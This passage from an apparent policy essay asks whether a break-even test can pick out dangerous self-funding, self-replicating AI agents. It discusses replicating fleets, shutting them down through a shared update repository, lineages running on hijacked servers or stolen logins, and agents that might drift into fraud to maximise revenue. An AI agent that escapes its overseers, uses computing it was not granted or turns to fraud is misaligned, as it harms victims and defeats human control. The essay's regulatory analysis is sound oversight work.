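Nodes also inherited a caution setting. While income was flowing, the less cautious half had about 50% more children per day than the more cautious half, and they were no more likely to die when income stopped. Dogariu and Pouwelse infer that selection favoured nodes that were quick to spend their money on copies. If this holds more generally, lineages that copy eagerly will come to outnumber those that save, even if they are rare at first. But the evidence is mixed. By day 450, the most cautious group made up about 43% of the fleet and the least cautious about 40%, while the middle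 group had shrunk. The pauses in income were also short, so nodes risked little by spending their savings.

The fleet's design also shows how much control people can keep over agents that cover their own costs. Every node rents its server through the same marketplace, so one outage or policy change could affect them all. Outside the simulation, each node also checks a shared code repository every minute and installs any update. Whoever controls the repository could presumably shut down the whole fleet with one update, however much money it had. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to replace this mechanism with voting, which would remove a means of control without changing the fleet's finances.

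### Can a lineage last while losing money?

A break-even test would classify agents with no revenue as safe, even if gifts paid for them to replicate. The €10,000 fleet never earned any revenue, yet it grew from one node to 33. A larger gift, such as $1 million left in an agent's wallet by an admirer, would pay for 1,000 copies at $30 each and then run them all for about eight months at $4 a day per copy.

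Supporters can also donate enough each month to cover a lineage's losses. The lineage then has a sponsor in an economic sense, but there may be no single person who could stop it by refusing to pay. A lineage also doesn't need income if it runs on computing that nobody has paid for, which is the case Crawley and Tanaka mainly have in mind.

*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows that the total number of unauthorised lineages can keep rising even if each one eventually dies out, while a growing population of authorised agents keeps producing new ones.

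Qu and colleagues add that an agent does not always have to be profitable, since making money in a narrow line of work or during occasional good periods may be enough. An agent that earns $200 on one day a month and nothing on the others loses money almost every day, but it still makes more than the $120 it needs for a 30-day month. Whether it counts as below break-even depends on the period measured.

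The premise holds only in a fairly narrow case. A lineage will run out of money if it pays for all its computing, receives no money except what it earns, and continues to operate at a loss. The growth model cannot predict when this will happen, because losses reduce savings and do not directly remove copies. The date depends on how much the lineage has saved and how many copies share those savings.

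### Necessity, sufficiency and open-ended persistence

An agent can replicate dangerously without breaking even. A loss-making lineage can multiply on an endowment, a willing sponsor's money or computing it doesn't pay for, and the harm it does has no obvious connection with its income. If its software sends fraudulent messages or attacks other computers, a fleet that lasts 153 days has plenty of time to do so.

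Breaking even is not sufficient to make an agent dangerous either. An agent can cover its costs and still hand its surplus to its owner, depend on a single host, or be unable to set up a working copy. Even without these limits, it must earn more than its running costs to replace copies that are removed. In the growth model, 100 copies that exactly break even would fall to about one in roughly 460 days.

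A defender of the test can accept nearly all of this and reply that break-even marks when an agent can keep running indefinitely, not when it becomes harmful. An endowment eventually runs out, and a sponsor can lose interest, go bankrupt or receive a court order. A self-funding agent has no such limit, so people can't wait for its money to run out. On this view, a law should single out self-funding agents because the problem they pose may never end by itself.

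Persistence may also make harm more likely over time. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent trying to maximise its revenue could find that illegal work pays better and gradually drift towards it, even if its developer didn't intend this. The longer the agent runs without anyone needing to renew its funding, the more opportunities it has to do so. A sponsor who pays a monthly bill at least has an occasion to ask what the agent has been doing.

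This argument is much better than the claim that agents become dangerous at break-even, and it explains why $4 might be a sensible threshold even though growth starts at $4.30. The $4.30 figure depends on how quickly hosts remove copies. If hosts became less vigilant and removed only 0.1% of copies a day, it would fall to $4.03, and a lineage could start growing without earning more. Break-even stays at $4 whatever the removal rate, and a lineage that grows out of its own income has to pass it first. A regulator who acted at $4 would be slightly early, which is usually better than being late when the number of copies can double in a month.

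But this reply is incomplete, because lineages that run on unpaid computing can last indefinitely with no income, and so can some endowed agents. A $36,500 investment that returns 4% a year after inflation produces $1,460 a year, or $4 a day, for as long as that return continues. An agent with that endowment could run without a customer or a living sponsor. It would pass the break-even test only if investment returns count as its own revenue.

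## What counts as revenue

Qu and colleagues' formula doesn't specify where revenue must come from, so it doesn't determine whether the agent with the $36,500 investment passes the break-even test. The agent receives $4 a day from strangers, but somebody gave it the capital and it has never done any work.

The best defence of the test was that it marks when an agent can keep running indefinitely. That suggests counting money only if it could keep arriving after the agent's supporters have all lost interest, which would include the investment returns but not the $36,500. This rule also gives sensible results for other endowments. At a return of 4% after inflation, an endowment can cover an agent's costs forever only if it is at least 25 times the annual cost, so the returns on a smaller one would fail the test.

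### Sales, prizes, gifts and credits

Sales to strangers are the easiest case and should count, minus any refunds. Someone who pays 50 cents for a product description wants the description and doesn't care whether the agent survives. If that customer leaves, another may come. Payments from publishing platforms should count too. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that reportedly made about $200 this way in a week, from more than 2,000 blog posts.

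A prize from an open competition should also count, since the organiser would have paid whoever won. But if a sponsor funds a contest that only its own agent can win, the prize is a gift and should not count as revenue.

Gifts should not count as revenue, because otherwise almost every ordinary agent would meet the threshold. If a sponsor gives an agent the $4 a day it costs to run, counting that money as revenue would classify the agent as self-funding, even though the sponsor could stop it by ending the payments. A tip for a service the agent has just performed is closer to a sale and can be treated as one.

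Platform credits are usually discounts. If a cloud company gives new customers $300 of free hosting, an agent that spends $1 a day on its server can use the credit for 300 days, but can't pay its model provider with it. Such credits reduce the agent's costs and should not count as revenue. Credits that a marketplace pays for finished work should count as revenue to the extent that the agent can use them.

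Many crypto agents raise money by issuing tokens. A company that sells shares doesn't record the proceeds as revenue, because the buyers get a claim on the company. Proceeds from a token that entitles holders to part of an agent's income should be excluded for the same reason. A meme coin typically carries no such claim, so selling newly issued ones to strangers is more like selling collectibles. Those proceeds should count as revenue for as long as people keep buying.

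### When the sponsor is the customer

Suppose an agent costs $4 a day to run and sells two product descriptions to strangers for 50 cents each. Its sponsor covers the missing $3. The sponsor then stops sending the $3 and instead buys a third description for $3. The agent now has $4 of revenue and breaks even, though it still depends on the sponsor for the same $3. This is round-tripping, in which a sponsor disguises a subsidy as income by buying the agent's output. If the agent also rents its server from the sponsor, some of the money goes back to the sponsor.

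Tax authorities have a similar problem with companies in the same group, which can move profits to a low-tax country by overcharging or undercharging each other. Their answer is the arm's-length principle, set out in Article 9 of the OECD's *Model Tax Convention*, the template for many tax treaties. If related companies trade on terms that independent companies would not have agreed, the authority may tax the profits that would have arisen on independent terms. Under the same principle, the agent's third description is worth 50 cents, because that is what strangers pay. The agent's revenue is then $1.50, the other $2.50 is a gift, and the agent loses $2.50 a day.

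A law that restricted self-funding agents would give most sponsors a reason to understate their agents' revenue. Suppose an agent costs $4 a day to run and customers would pay $5 a day for its work. The sponsor could collect the $5 itself and pay the agent only $3.50, so that the agent's accounts showed a loss of 50 cents. The OECD's *Transfer Pricing Guidelines*, which explain how to apply the arm's-length principle, include a method for this. It starts from the price the final customer paid and subtracts the margin an independent reseller would have kept. If that margin were 10%, the agent's revenue would be $4.50 and it would count as self-funding.

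The arm's-length principle is less help when the price is fair. The sponsor in the first example could buy six extra descriptions at 50 cents each, which also comes to $3. The guidelines allow authorities to disregard some transactions that independent businesses acting rationally would not have made, and this might cover six descriptions that nobody needed. But if the sponsor is an online shop that needs the descriptions, the sales would be acceptable under tax law, which is concerned with how much profit the agent made. They would still not show that the agent can do without its sponsor, which is what a break-even law is meant to test, because the shop can stop buying at any time. The law should therefore exclude purchases for the sponsor's own use, even at a fair price, and count anything the sponsor resells to strangers at the arm's-length price.

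### Truth Terminal's gifts

The chatbot Truth Terminal, created by Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, became famous as an AI that made itself rich. According to the technology news site The Information, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin in the summer of 2024. Someone later created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, in its honour. The bot promoted GOAT without Ayrey asking it to, and within ten days the currency was worth over $500 million.

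Most of that money belonged to other people. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) debunked a viral story that the bot had launched GOAT, citing Ayrey's admission that neither he nor the bot had created it. The bot's share came from traders who sent it tokens. Daily Dot, an internet-culture news site, put the bot's wallet at nearly half a million dollars and attributed the money to these donations.

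The Information describes Andreessen's payment as a gift, Daily Dot as an investment, and Protos as a grant to Ayrey rather than to the bot. None of these is revenue, so the disagreement doesn't affect a break-even test.

The donated tokens are harder to classify. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* (2024) compares the wallet to a billboard. Anyone could see what was in it, so sending the bot a new token was a cheap way to advertise the token, and a mention from the bot could be worth a great deal. By then the wallet held more than 300 tokens, most with no real value. If a sender had paid for an agreed endorsement, the tokens would have been an advertising fee and should count as revenue. Tokens sent only in the hope of a mention are better treated as gifts, because the bot owed nothing for them.

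### Paper wealth and spendable money

A gain is realised when the owner sells the asset and unrealised until then. Blockworks reported that traders gave Truth Terminal nearly two million GOAT, and that the price rose sixteenfold in less than two weeks, taking the value of all GOAT to over $800 million. With roughly a billion GOAT in existence, the bot's holding was worth about $1.6 million. The original gift accounted for only about $100,000 of this, and the other $1.5 million was an unrealised gain.

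Such gains can disappear quickly. Traders also sent the bot SCOOP tokens, which were worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later that day. If changes in market price counted as revenue, the bot would have lost $2.6 million that day without doing anything.

Even a steady price can be misleading, because it applies to small sales. Many meme coins trade against a pool, an automated fund that holds both the token and ordinary money. A common type of pool sets prices so that the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same. Suppose a pool holds one million tokens and $1 million, so that a token costs about $1, and an agent has four million tokens. On paper the agent has $4 million. If it sells them all, the pool ends up with five million tokens and must keep $200,000 to preserve the product:

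1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 5,000,000 × 200,000

Ignoring fees, the agent receives $800,000, a fifth of the tokens' paper value, and the price falls to 4 cents. It could never get more than $1 million from this pool, however many tokens it had.

Companies can also be rich on paper but short of money. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry, describes one that valued its 7.3 billion tokens at $703.4 million in a filing by multiplying the number of tokens by the market price. In the same filing, the company reported substantial doubt that it could stay in business for another year.

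A break-even test should count a gain on an asset only when the agent sells the asset or spends it, for example by paying a host in tokens. Trading profits should count on this basis, minus trading losses. The agent or its owner can still choose when to sell, and can make the agent look poor by selling its losing investments and keeping the winners.

### Truth Terminal's accounts

By January 2025, Truth Terminal had more than 500 donated tokens with a paper value of $43 million (Vasileva, 2025, *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*). One token, BORI, made up more than half of that value. Vasileva thought selling the tokens would essentially kill the projects behind them.

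Some of the wealth did turn into money. That month Ayrey arranged a private sale of 15 million FARTCOIN, another donated meme coin. The coins would have been worth about $21.8 million at $1.45 each, the price Vasileva quotes for two days later. The proceeds were probably lower, because the buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that disturbed the market.

If the bot cost $100 a day to run, an invented figure, its costs would have totalled $19,800 over the 198 days from Andreessen's gift on 9 July 2024 to 23 January 2025. Whether it broke even over that period depends almost entirely on what counts as revenue.

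| What counts as revenue | Amount | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from customers | None reported | −$19,800 |
| Andreessen's gift as well | $50,000 | +$30,200 |
| The FARTCOIN sale as well | Up to about $21.8 million | Up to about +$21.8 million |
| The token portfolio alone, at market prices | About $43 million | About +$43 million |

The first row is the right one for a test of earning, because selling a donated token only converts a gift into cash. Excluding all proceeds from donated assets is also simpler than separating the gift from any trading gain. Counting only a token's later rise in value as earnings would require valuing hundreds of obscure tokens on the day each one arrived.

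The bot never legally owned the money. In October 2024, Blockworks noted that the bot could not yet sign transactions. Ayrey said at the time that he managed its wallet and would transfer the wallet to a trust or similar entity, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. Pandey's *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (2025) reports that a later review found him legally responsible for the wallet. In January 2025 he set up a foundation to hold the assets. His lawyers were also looking for a way to assign them to the bot without leaving him with a huge tax bill based on their paper value. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) describes the foundation as a short-term solution and says the ultimate goal is to make the bot autonomous.

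A test that counted only money an agent legally owned would therefore show no revenue for any agent. The test has to count what people pay for the agent's work, whoever holds the money. It can be hard to tell which payments qualify. Ayrey held 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him, presumably because of the bot, but the tokens were in his personal wallet and he could do what he liked with them.

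### Proceeds of fraud

Money from fraud should count as revenue because it can pay for servers just as wages can. If stolen money were excluded, an agent could stay below the threshold by stealing instead of working, which would reward the drift into crime that Qu and colleagues fear. People already use language models for spam and phishing.

One objection to counting stolen money as revenue is that it belongs to the victims. The US Supreme Court rejected the same objection in tax law when it held in *James v. United States* (1961) that embezzled money is taxable income, even though the embezzler has to pay it back. An agent's accounts can treat repayments like refunds and subtract them when they happen.

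Revenue should include everything that looks like a sale, because this is easier and safer than excluding the proceeds of fraud. Fraud is already a crime, so the authorities can act against the agent without a break-even test once they know about it. Until then, payments from victims will look like ordinary sales, and a regulator who had to exclude them would first have to prove the fraud.

### Too narrow or too broad

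A definition limited to lawful sales would miss an agent that funded itself through donations or crime. Truth Terminal earned nothing under that definition, yet $21.8 million would keep it running for almost 600 years at $100 a day.

Gifts can matter for much poorer agents too. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put groups of six agents in simulated worlds for 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 units a day plus a small amount for every call to its model, and stopped when it had none left. Solving cybersecurity tasks was the only source of new energy, but agents could give energy to one another. In the 12 main runs, the agents started with 2,736 units in total and earned another 944, so about three-quarters of their energy was endowment. On 34 occasions, an agent with too little energy for the next daily deduction received a transfer, and in 30 of these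 cases it was still running after the deduction.

However, the average agent in these runs lasted only about 11 days. The transfers helped individual agents last longer but could not replace the energy the group was using up. This supports leaving gifts out of a test meant to identify agents that can run indefinitely.

Counting gifts as revenue would put Truth Terminal over the threshold, but the result would depend on when the money arrived. An agent that received $1,000 in January and cost $4 a day would be self-funding in January but not in February, even though the same money paid its costs in both months. Counting the agent's whole balance instead of its income would avoid this, but the law would then restrict agents with large balances whether or not they had earned anything. A separate limit on large reserves may be worth setting, since unearned money pays for copies as easily as profits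 do, but calling those reserves revenue would obscure the change of test.

### A workable definition

An agent's revenue over a period could be defined as the money, or anything it can readily spend, that it or someone acting for it receives from outside its lineage in return for goods, services or the use of its assets. Some further rules are needed:

- Purchases by the sponsor, or by anyone who controls the agent or shares an owner with it, do not count, unless the buyer resells the output to strangers. In that case they count at the arm's-length price.
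- Gifts, grants, investments and loans do not count, and neither do the proceeds of selling donated assets.
- Interest and similar returns count, even on donated capital.
- Gains on assets the agent bought count when it sells or spends them, after subtracting losses.
- Money obtained by fraud or theft counts until the agent returns it.

This definition still misclassifies some agents. Truth Terminal would fail if the foundation left the FARTCOIN money in a wallet, but would pass if it put $21.8 million in an account paying 4%, which would earn about $870,000 a year. The deposit would not make the bot any more independent. An agent could also borrow against tokens that had risen in price and cover its costs with the loan for years without realising a gain.

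The related-party rule doesn't cover wealthy admirers. Someone with no control over an agent could pay it $10,000 for a product description worth 50 cents, and the whole amount would count as revenue. A regulator could cap every sale at the market price, but that wouldn't work for art or jokes, which people may buy because an AI made them.

The definition makes the opposite error with small donors. An agent that costs $4 a day to run could cover its costs if 1,200 people each gave it 10 cents a month, and new donors could replace those who left, just as new customers do. The definition would count none of this money as revenue.

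## What counts as a cost

The agent that writes product descriptions earns $5 a day. Whether it is self-funding depends on which costs go into its accounts.

| Costs counted | Cost per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the agent pays, with inference on its sponsor's flat subscription | $1.50 | +$3.50 |
| Everything at list price | $4.00 | +$1.00 |
| Everything at list price, plus ten minutes of human help at $30 an hour | $9.00 | −$4.00 |

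The agent does the same work for the same customers in all three rows. In the first, the sponsor already has a subscription with a fixed monthly fee and lets the agent use it. The second uses list prices, which are what a stranger would pay for the same computing without a discount or gift. In the third, the sponsor also spends ten minutes a day fixing problems.

### Who pays and what record it leaves

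| Cost | Who usually pays | Usual record |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The sponsor, through an account with a model provider | Amount of text processed per request; monthly invoice |
| Hosting | The sponsor, by card | Hours of running time; monthly invoice |
| Tools | The sponsor, often on the inference bill | Number of calls |
| Accounts | The sponsor, who also opens them | Receipts for memberships and domains |
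| Fees | The agent, out of its payments | Blockchain entry or marketplace statement |
| Failed attempts | Whoever pays for inference and tools | Mixed in with successful calls |
| Human help | The helper, in time | Often none |

Inference is the best-documented cost. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, roughly four characters long). Each response comes with a count of the tokens it used. But an invoice may show only what the customer paid. Companies that buy Claude through Amazon's marketplace get a single-line bill in units of one cent, and Anthropic applies any negotiated discount by reporting fewer units. To work out the cost at list price, a regulator would also need the token counts.

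Hosting costs are harder to divide when several agents share a free allowance. Anthropic gives each organisation 1,550 free hours a month for running code, then charges 5 cents an hour. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so two agents could run code around the clock for free. A third would bring the monthly bill to $30.50. If the third agent were charged the full amount, it would pay about $1 a day, enough to wipe out the surplus in our example. Split equally, the bill would be about 34 cents a day for each agent, compared with $1.20 a day each at list price.

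Tools can also raise the inference bill. A web search costs one cent, and its results are charged as input when the model reads them and again in later turns of the same conversation. Anthropic doesn't charge for a search that fails with an error, but an agent that writes a bad product description still pays for that attempt and the next one.

Marketplaces often deduct a commission before they pay the seller. If the agent receives $5 after a 20% commission, its customers paid $6.25. The accounts can show either $6.25 of revenue and $1.25 of cost, or $5 of revenue and no commission. Subtracting the commission from the $5 would count it twice.

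### Human help

Unpaid human help should count as a cost. A sponsor may restart a crashed script, answer an angry customer or pass an identity check, and rarely charges for it. Leaving this help out makes the agent look more independent than it is, because the help ends if the sponsor leaves. At $30 an hour, two minutes of help a day would use up the agent's $1 daily surplus.

Counting every minute of a sponsor's time would overstate the agent's costs. Some sponsors will read everything their agent writes because they enjoy it. Others would have a reason to overreport their hours, since higher costs would keep the agent below the legal threshold.

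A better measure is what the agent would lose without the help. If the sponsor stops helping for two weeks and revenue falls from $5 to $4.50 a day, the help was worth 50 cents a day to the agent, whatever the sponsor's time was worth. An abandoned agent would still have a surplus of 50 cents a day, whereas the third row of the table shows a $4 loss. If revenue fell to zero instead, the agent would have to hire a replacement or close, and the full $5 would be the right figure.

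Some of the help an agent receives cannot be priced sensibly. For example, a sponsor may need only ten minutes, once, to verify an account with a passport. Spread over a year, that time costs little more than a cent a day, but the agent might have no customers without it. It is better to record such help as a dependency than to price it.

### Flat subscriptions and metered prices

Inference is the largest item in the example, and its price varies the most. *The 105× Subscription Leverage* (Bob, 2026), a blog post of 4 March written in the voice of an AI agent, estimated that running the agent cost $200 a month on a subscription and would have cost about $21,000 a month at metered prices. The metered figure assumes 21 long sessions a day at about $26 each and 32 short ones at about $5 each.

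This is one operator's own estimate, made without a log of the agent's tokens, and Bob gives a margin of error of 50% either way. It also uses the price of an older model, Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic still lists at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Alderson's *No, it doesn't cost Anthropic 5k per Claude Code user* gives the price of the newer Opus 4.6 as $5 and $25. At Opus 4.6 prices, the metered bill for the same tokens would be about $7,000 and the gap would be 35-fold. At Opus 5.5 prices, the gap would be 28-fold.

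Caching could shrink the gap further. Each long session has about 15 turns, and the model starts with roughly 80,000 tokens of instructions and background. Sending those tokens 15 times at the full Opus 4 price would cost $18. But Anthropic lets customers store text for a few minutes and reread it at a tenth of the input price on most models. Storing the 80,000 tokens once and rereading them 14 times would cost $3.18. Bob assumed some caching but didn't state how much.

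Other estimates are nearer to the corrected figure. Codesota (2026) describes an experiment in which SemiAnalysis, a research firm, bought every Anthropic and OpenAI subscription and ran coding tasks until it reached the weekly limits. Anthropic's $20 plan provided $400 of inference at list price, 20 times the plan's price, and the multiple was larger on more expensive plans. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* cites a *Forbes* report on an analysis by Cursor, a coding company that competes with Anthropic. A $200 plan could use up to $2,000 of computing one year and, according to a second source, about $5,000 the next.

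Alderson thinks the $5,000 is the retail price of the usage, and that *Forbes*' sources mistook it for Anthropic's own expense. This seems likely. So a day of inference can have three different costs: what the provider spends to supply it, what the sponsor pays, and what an outside customer would pay at metered rates. An AI company that ran its own agents could choose any of the three as their cost.

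Subscription terms also change quickly. On 4 April 2026, Anthropic's flat-rate plans stopped covering third-party agent software such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source program. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that users could still run Claude through such tools if they paid by use. According to The Next Web (2026), thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* puts one heavy user's new bill at $25 to $50 a day.

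The block had apparently eased by June. Zed, which makes a code editor, warned its users that from 15 June their agents would draw on a separate monthly credit instead of their ordinary subscription limits. Anthropic paused the change that day, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirmed that third-party apps still drew on those limits.

In October, Anthropic added metered credit to several plans, including $100 a month with Max and $200 with Ultra. AI Toolbox lists those same amounts as the plans' monthly prices. The agent in the example uses $75 of inference a month, so a sponsor who already paid for Max could run it on the credit without an extra bill. Over 2026, an agent like this could have gone from a $3.50 surplus to a $1 surplus and back because its provider changed its billing terms.

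The relevant price for inference is the lowest one the agent could get by itself, which today probably means paying by use. A defender of actual bills could object that a subscription also has a public price. If the agent bought its own $20 plan, its inference would cost 67 cents a day and its surplus would be $2.83. That figure would be right if the agent could keep the plan after its sponsor left, but a plan in the sponsor's name would probably end when the sponsor stopped paying.

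Even then, "list price" needs a definition. Anthropic halves the price of Opus 5.5 for customers who can wait for their results and doubles it for those who want them faster. The agent's $2.50 of inference would cost $1.25 on the slow service, raising its surplus from $1 to $2.25, and $5 on the fast one, turning that surplus into a $1.50 loss. A regulator should start with the service the agent uses, but an agent that could sell the same descriptions a day later wouldn't need the fast one.

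### Computing that nobody pays for

Suppose an agent runs on a hijacked server and uses a stolen login for its model. If only the costs it actually pays count, it has none, so one cent of income makes it self-funding. Under Qu and colleagues' formula, it would qualify with no income at all, because zero revenue covers zero costs. If computing is instead counted at list price, an agent that earned one cent and used $4 of computing a day would show a daily loss of $3.99 and fail the test, even though it would keep running.

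Free computing is often innocent, as when a student runs an agent on a university cluster or a hosting company gives new customers a trial. If only actual bills counted as costs, the student's agent would be self-funding after selling one description for 50 cents, even though the university could switch it off that afternoon. That rule would therefore bring many hobby projects within the law. Counting list prices instead would exempt the agent on the hijacked server, a much more worrying case.

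Computing provided by a university and computing taken from a hijacked server look identical in the agent's accounts. But the university is a sponsor that knows it is providing the computing and can withdraw it, while the server's owner can't stop the use because they don't know about it. A company that unknowingly pays for agents it thought it had shut down is in much the same position as the server's owner.

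### Open-weight models, owned hardware and training

An agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight (freely downloadable) model gets no inference bill. If it rents the processors, the cost is counted under hosting instead. If the sponsor owns them, the accountant has to decide what a day's use is worth.

Suppose the sponsor bought a $2,000 graphics card that uses 300 watts and should last four years. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $1.08 a day. Spreading the purchase price over four years adds $1.37, for a total of $2.45 a day. The agent may pay none of this, only the electricity, or the full amount.

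The cost of running a model on the sponsor's hardware can be checked against the price a commercial host charges for the same model. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* lists an open-weight model at $1.40 per million tokens of input and $4.40 per million of output. At the Opus 5.5 price, the agent's $2.50 could pay for 375,000 tokens of input and 50,000 of output. The same number of tokens would cost about 75 cents with GLM 5.3, less than a third of the daily cost of the sponsor's card. The card would probably hold only a smaller model, which should be cheaper still to buy from a host. A commercial host can share its hardware among many customers, while the sponsor's card may sit idle for most of the day. The host's list price can therefore be lower than the actual cost of using the sponsor's hardware, and an agent that loses money on that hardware might cover its costs by buying from a host.

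The reverse can also happen. Qu and colleagues cite a reported operating cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax's M2.5 model under certain configurations. The agent in the example has $3.50 a day left after its other bills, enough for three and a half hours of work at that rate. If a sponsor supplied the hardware and electricity, the agent could work all day.

A machine lent by a sponsor should be treated like other unpaid computing. The sponsor can take it back, so the accounts should include what the agent would pay to replace it. If the agent controlled a machine that nobody would reclaim, its only costs would be power, a network connection and eventually a new machine.

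Training should generally not count as a cost. The model's developer has already spent the money, and the agent can keep running whether or not the developer recovers it. Customers who pay metered prices already contribute towards training, so adding it separately would charge the agent twice. Codesota cites reported gross margins of 33–40% for OpenAI and Anthropic, and developers normally have to fund training from what remains after the direct cost of serving customers.

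The exception is training that the agent buys for itself. If it spends $90 adapting an open-weight model and uses the result for 90 days, the training counts as a cost of $1 a day. Charging the whole $90 on the first day would make the agent look insolvent, and ignoring it would make every later day look too profitable.

### A comparison with below-cost pricing

Competition lawyers have argued for decades about how to define cost, because a company engages in predatory pricing when it sells below cost to drive out a rival. In a 1975 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed using marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Business accounts rarely show this, so Areeda and Turner accepted average variable cost as a substitute. This is the total of the costs that rise with output, divided by the number of units.

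The EU's Court of Justice used two cost thresholds in *AKZO v Commission* (1991), a case about a chemicals company accused of trying to eliminate a smaller competitor. A dominant company's prices were abusive if they were below average variable cost. Prices between that and average total cost, which also includes fixed costs such as rent, were abusive only if they were part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. Whether a cost was fixed or variable could also be disputed. The Court treated AKZO's labour as a fixed cost because spending on it had not followed changes in output.

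By the same reasoning, a flat subscription is a fixed cost, because the sponsor pays the same monthly fee however many product descriptions the agent writes. A test based on variable cost would therefore exclude the subscription, just as a test based on the agent's own bills does.

Total cost is a better basis for a break-even law than variable cost, because the best argument for such a law is about agents that can continue indefinitely. It should be calculated at the prices the agent would pay without a sponsor. Variable cost is useful for deciding whether to keep operating today. If a sponsor has paid for an agent's server through December, the agent can continue until then by earning enough to cover its other costs of $3 a day, but it will need another server in January.

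*AKZO* also suggests a way to handle unpaid computing, by using both cost bases and looking at other evidence when they disagree:

- An agent that earns less than its actual bills is not self-funding.
- An agent that earns at least the list price of everything it needs is self-funding.
- For an agent in between, the regulator asks who covers the difference and whether they know it. If someone does so knowingly, the agent has a sponsor. If nobody does, the law treats it as self-funding.

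If an agent earned $3 a day while its sponsor's subscription covered inference, and its costs were $1.50 in actual bills but $4 at list price, it would be in the middle group. It would stay below the threshold because the sponsor knows about the subscription. The agent on the hijacked server would also be in the middle group, but it would meet the threshold.

This rule needs an adjustment for an agent whose computing bills exceed the list price. If it could rent the same computing for less than it earns, it should count as self-funding. Proving what a supplier knew will also be much harder than adding up invoices. Once a regulator can prove that a server's owner doesn't know about an agent, the regulator can tell the owner, who can shut the agent down.

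Unlike a company accused of predatory pricing, which wants its costs to look low, a sponsor trying to keep an agent below a break-even threshold wants the agent's costs to look high. The sponsor could charge the agent $10 a day for a $1 server. Counting such charges only up to list price would prevent this, much as the arm's-length rule limits distortions in revenue.

### Changing prices

An agent that earns $5 a day and spends $4 on inference and $1.50 on other costs loses 50 cents a day. If the price of its inference falls to $2.50 a day, it makes a $1 surplus, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. If a statute set the threshold at break-even, AI companies' prices would therefore partly determine how many agents it covered. Opus 5.5 costs 73% less per token than Opus 4, but prices can also go up. Willison notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that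 both companies released new frontier models at higher metered prices in April 2026. After such an increase, agents could fall below the threshold even if they had become more capable.

Legislators could keep the threshold fixed by using prices from the year the law passed, but the test would then compare an agent's current income with outdated costs. Suppose an agent earns $5 a day and costs $4 a day to run, but would have cost $5.50 in the reference year. The test would record a daily loss of 50 cents, although the agent actually has $1 left over each day.

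## How long an agent must cover its costs

A break-even test compares revenue with costs over some period, and the length of that period can decide the result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agent that writes product descriptions sells them in batches of 50 for $25. Each day it has a one in five chance of selling a batch, so it earns $5 a day on average, and it still costs $4 a day to run. Over a year it should make a profit of about $365. But it loses $4 on each day without a sale, and makes $21 on each day it sells a batch. A law that tested single days would therefore count the same agent as self-funding on some days and not on others.

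### Income and savings

Revenue and costs are flows, measured per day, while the money in the agent's wallet is a stock, measured at one moment. The break-even test compares the flows, but a host sees only whether the agent pays its bills. An agent that is losing money can keep paying them from savings for months, as in the earlier runway examples.

An agent that is profitable on average can also run out of money. If the batch-selling agent starts with $20, it has a one in three chance of selling nothing for five days and running out. With $100, its chance of ever running out is about one in ten, because it will usually build up more savings before a long bad spell. Qu and colleagues therefore expect a self-funding agent to keep reserves to absorb variance.

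An agent that costs $4 a day and earns exactly $4 every day can run forever. But if its income is irregular and only matches its costs on average, it will eventually run out of money, however large its reserve. For example, if agents with the same costs started with $100 and averaged $4 a day from random $25 sales, about half would run out within nine months. To last indefinitely, an agent with irregular income needs some savings and an average income above its costs.

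The accounts also have to spread a prepaid bill, such as a year's hosting, over the days it covers, as they do with the cost of training.

### The 271-day calculation

Suppose a regulator has to show that an agent's surplus is real and not just luck. The number of days of records it needs is roughly

n = (z × σ / m)²

Here m is the average daily surplus in the records, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the daily results spread around that average. For the batch-selling agent, m should be about $1 and σ is $10. The value of z depends on how sure the regulator wants to be.

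The formula works because averages settle down as records accumulate. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of an average over n days is σ divided by the square root of n. An agent whose true surplus was zero would then have only a 5% chance of showing an average more than 1.645 of these smaller standard deviations above zero. Setting z to 1.645 therefore gives one-sided 95% confidence:

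n = (1.645 × $10 / $1)² ≈ 271 days

After 271 days, the standard deviation of the average daily surplus is about 61 cents, and 1.645 times that is about $1. An average recorded surplus of $1 a day is then just large enough to count as evidence of a real surplus.

The wait depends heavily on the standard deviation and the surplus. With a standard deviation of $5, it would be 68 days. With a surplus of 50 cents instead of $1, it would be almost three years. Agents close to the threshold take the longest to classify, even though a clear legal answer matters most in those cases.

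Investors face the same problem when they ask whether a fund manager is skilled or lucky. In *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, Bailey and López de Prado worked out how long a fund's record must be to tell the difference. Their formula, which López de Prado (2017) presents in *The Sharp Razor*, gives about 273 days for our figures if the daily results follow a bell curve. It also allows for lopsided results, so the batch-selling agent, which has many small losses and a few large gains, needs only about 233 days. An agent that made $6 on four days out of five and lost $19 on the fifth would have the same average and standard deviation, but would need about 314 days.

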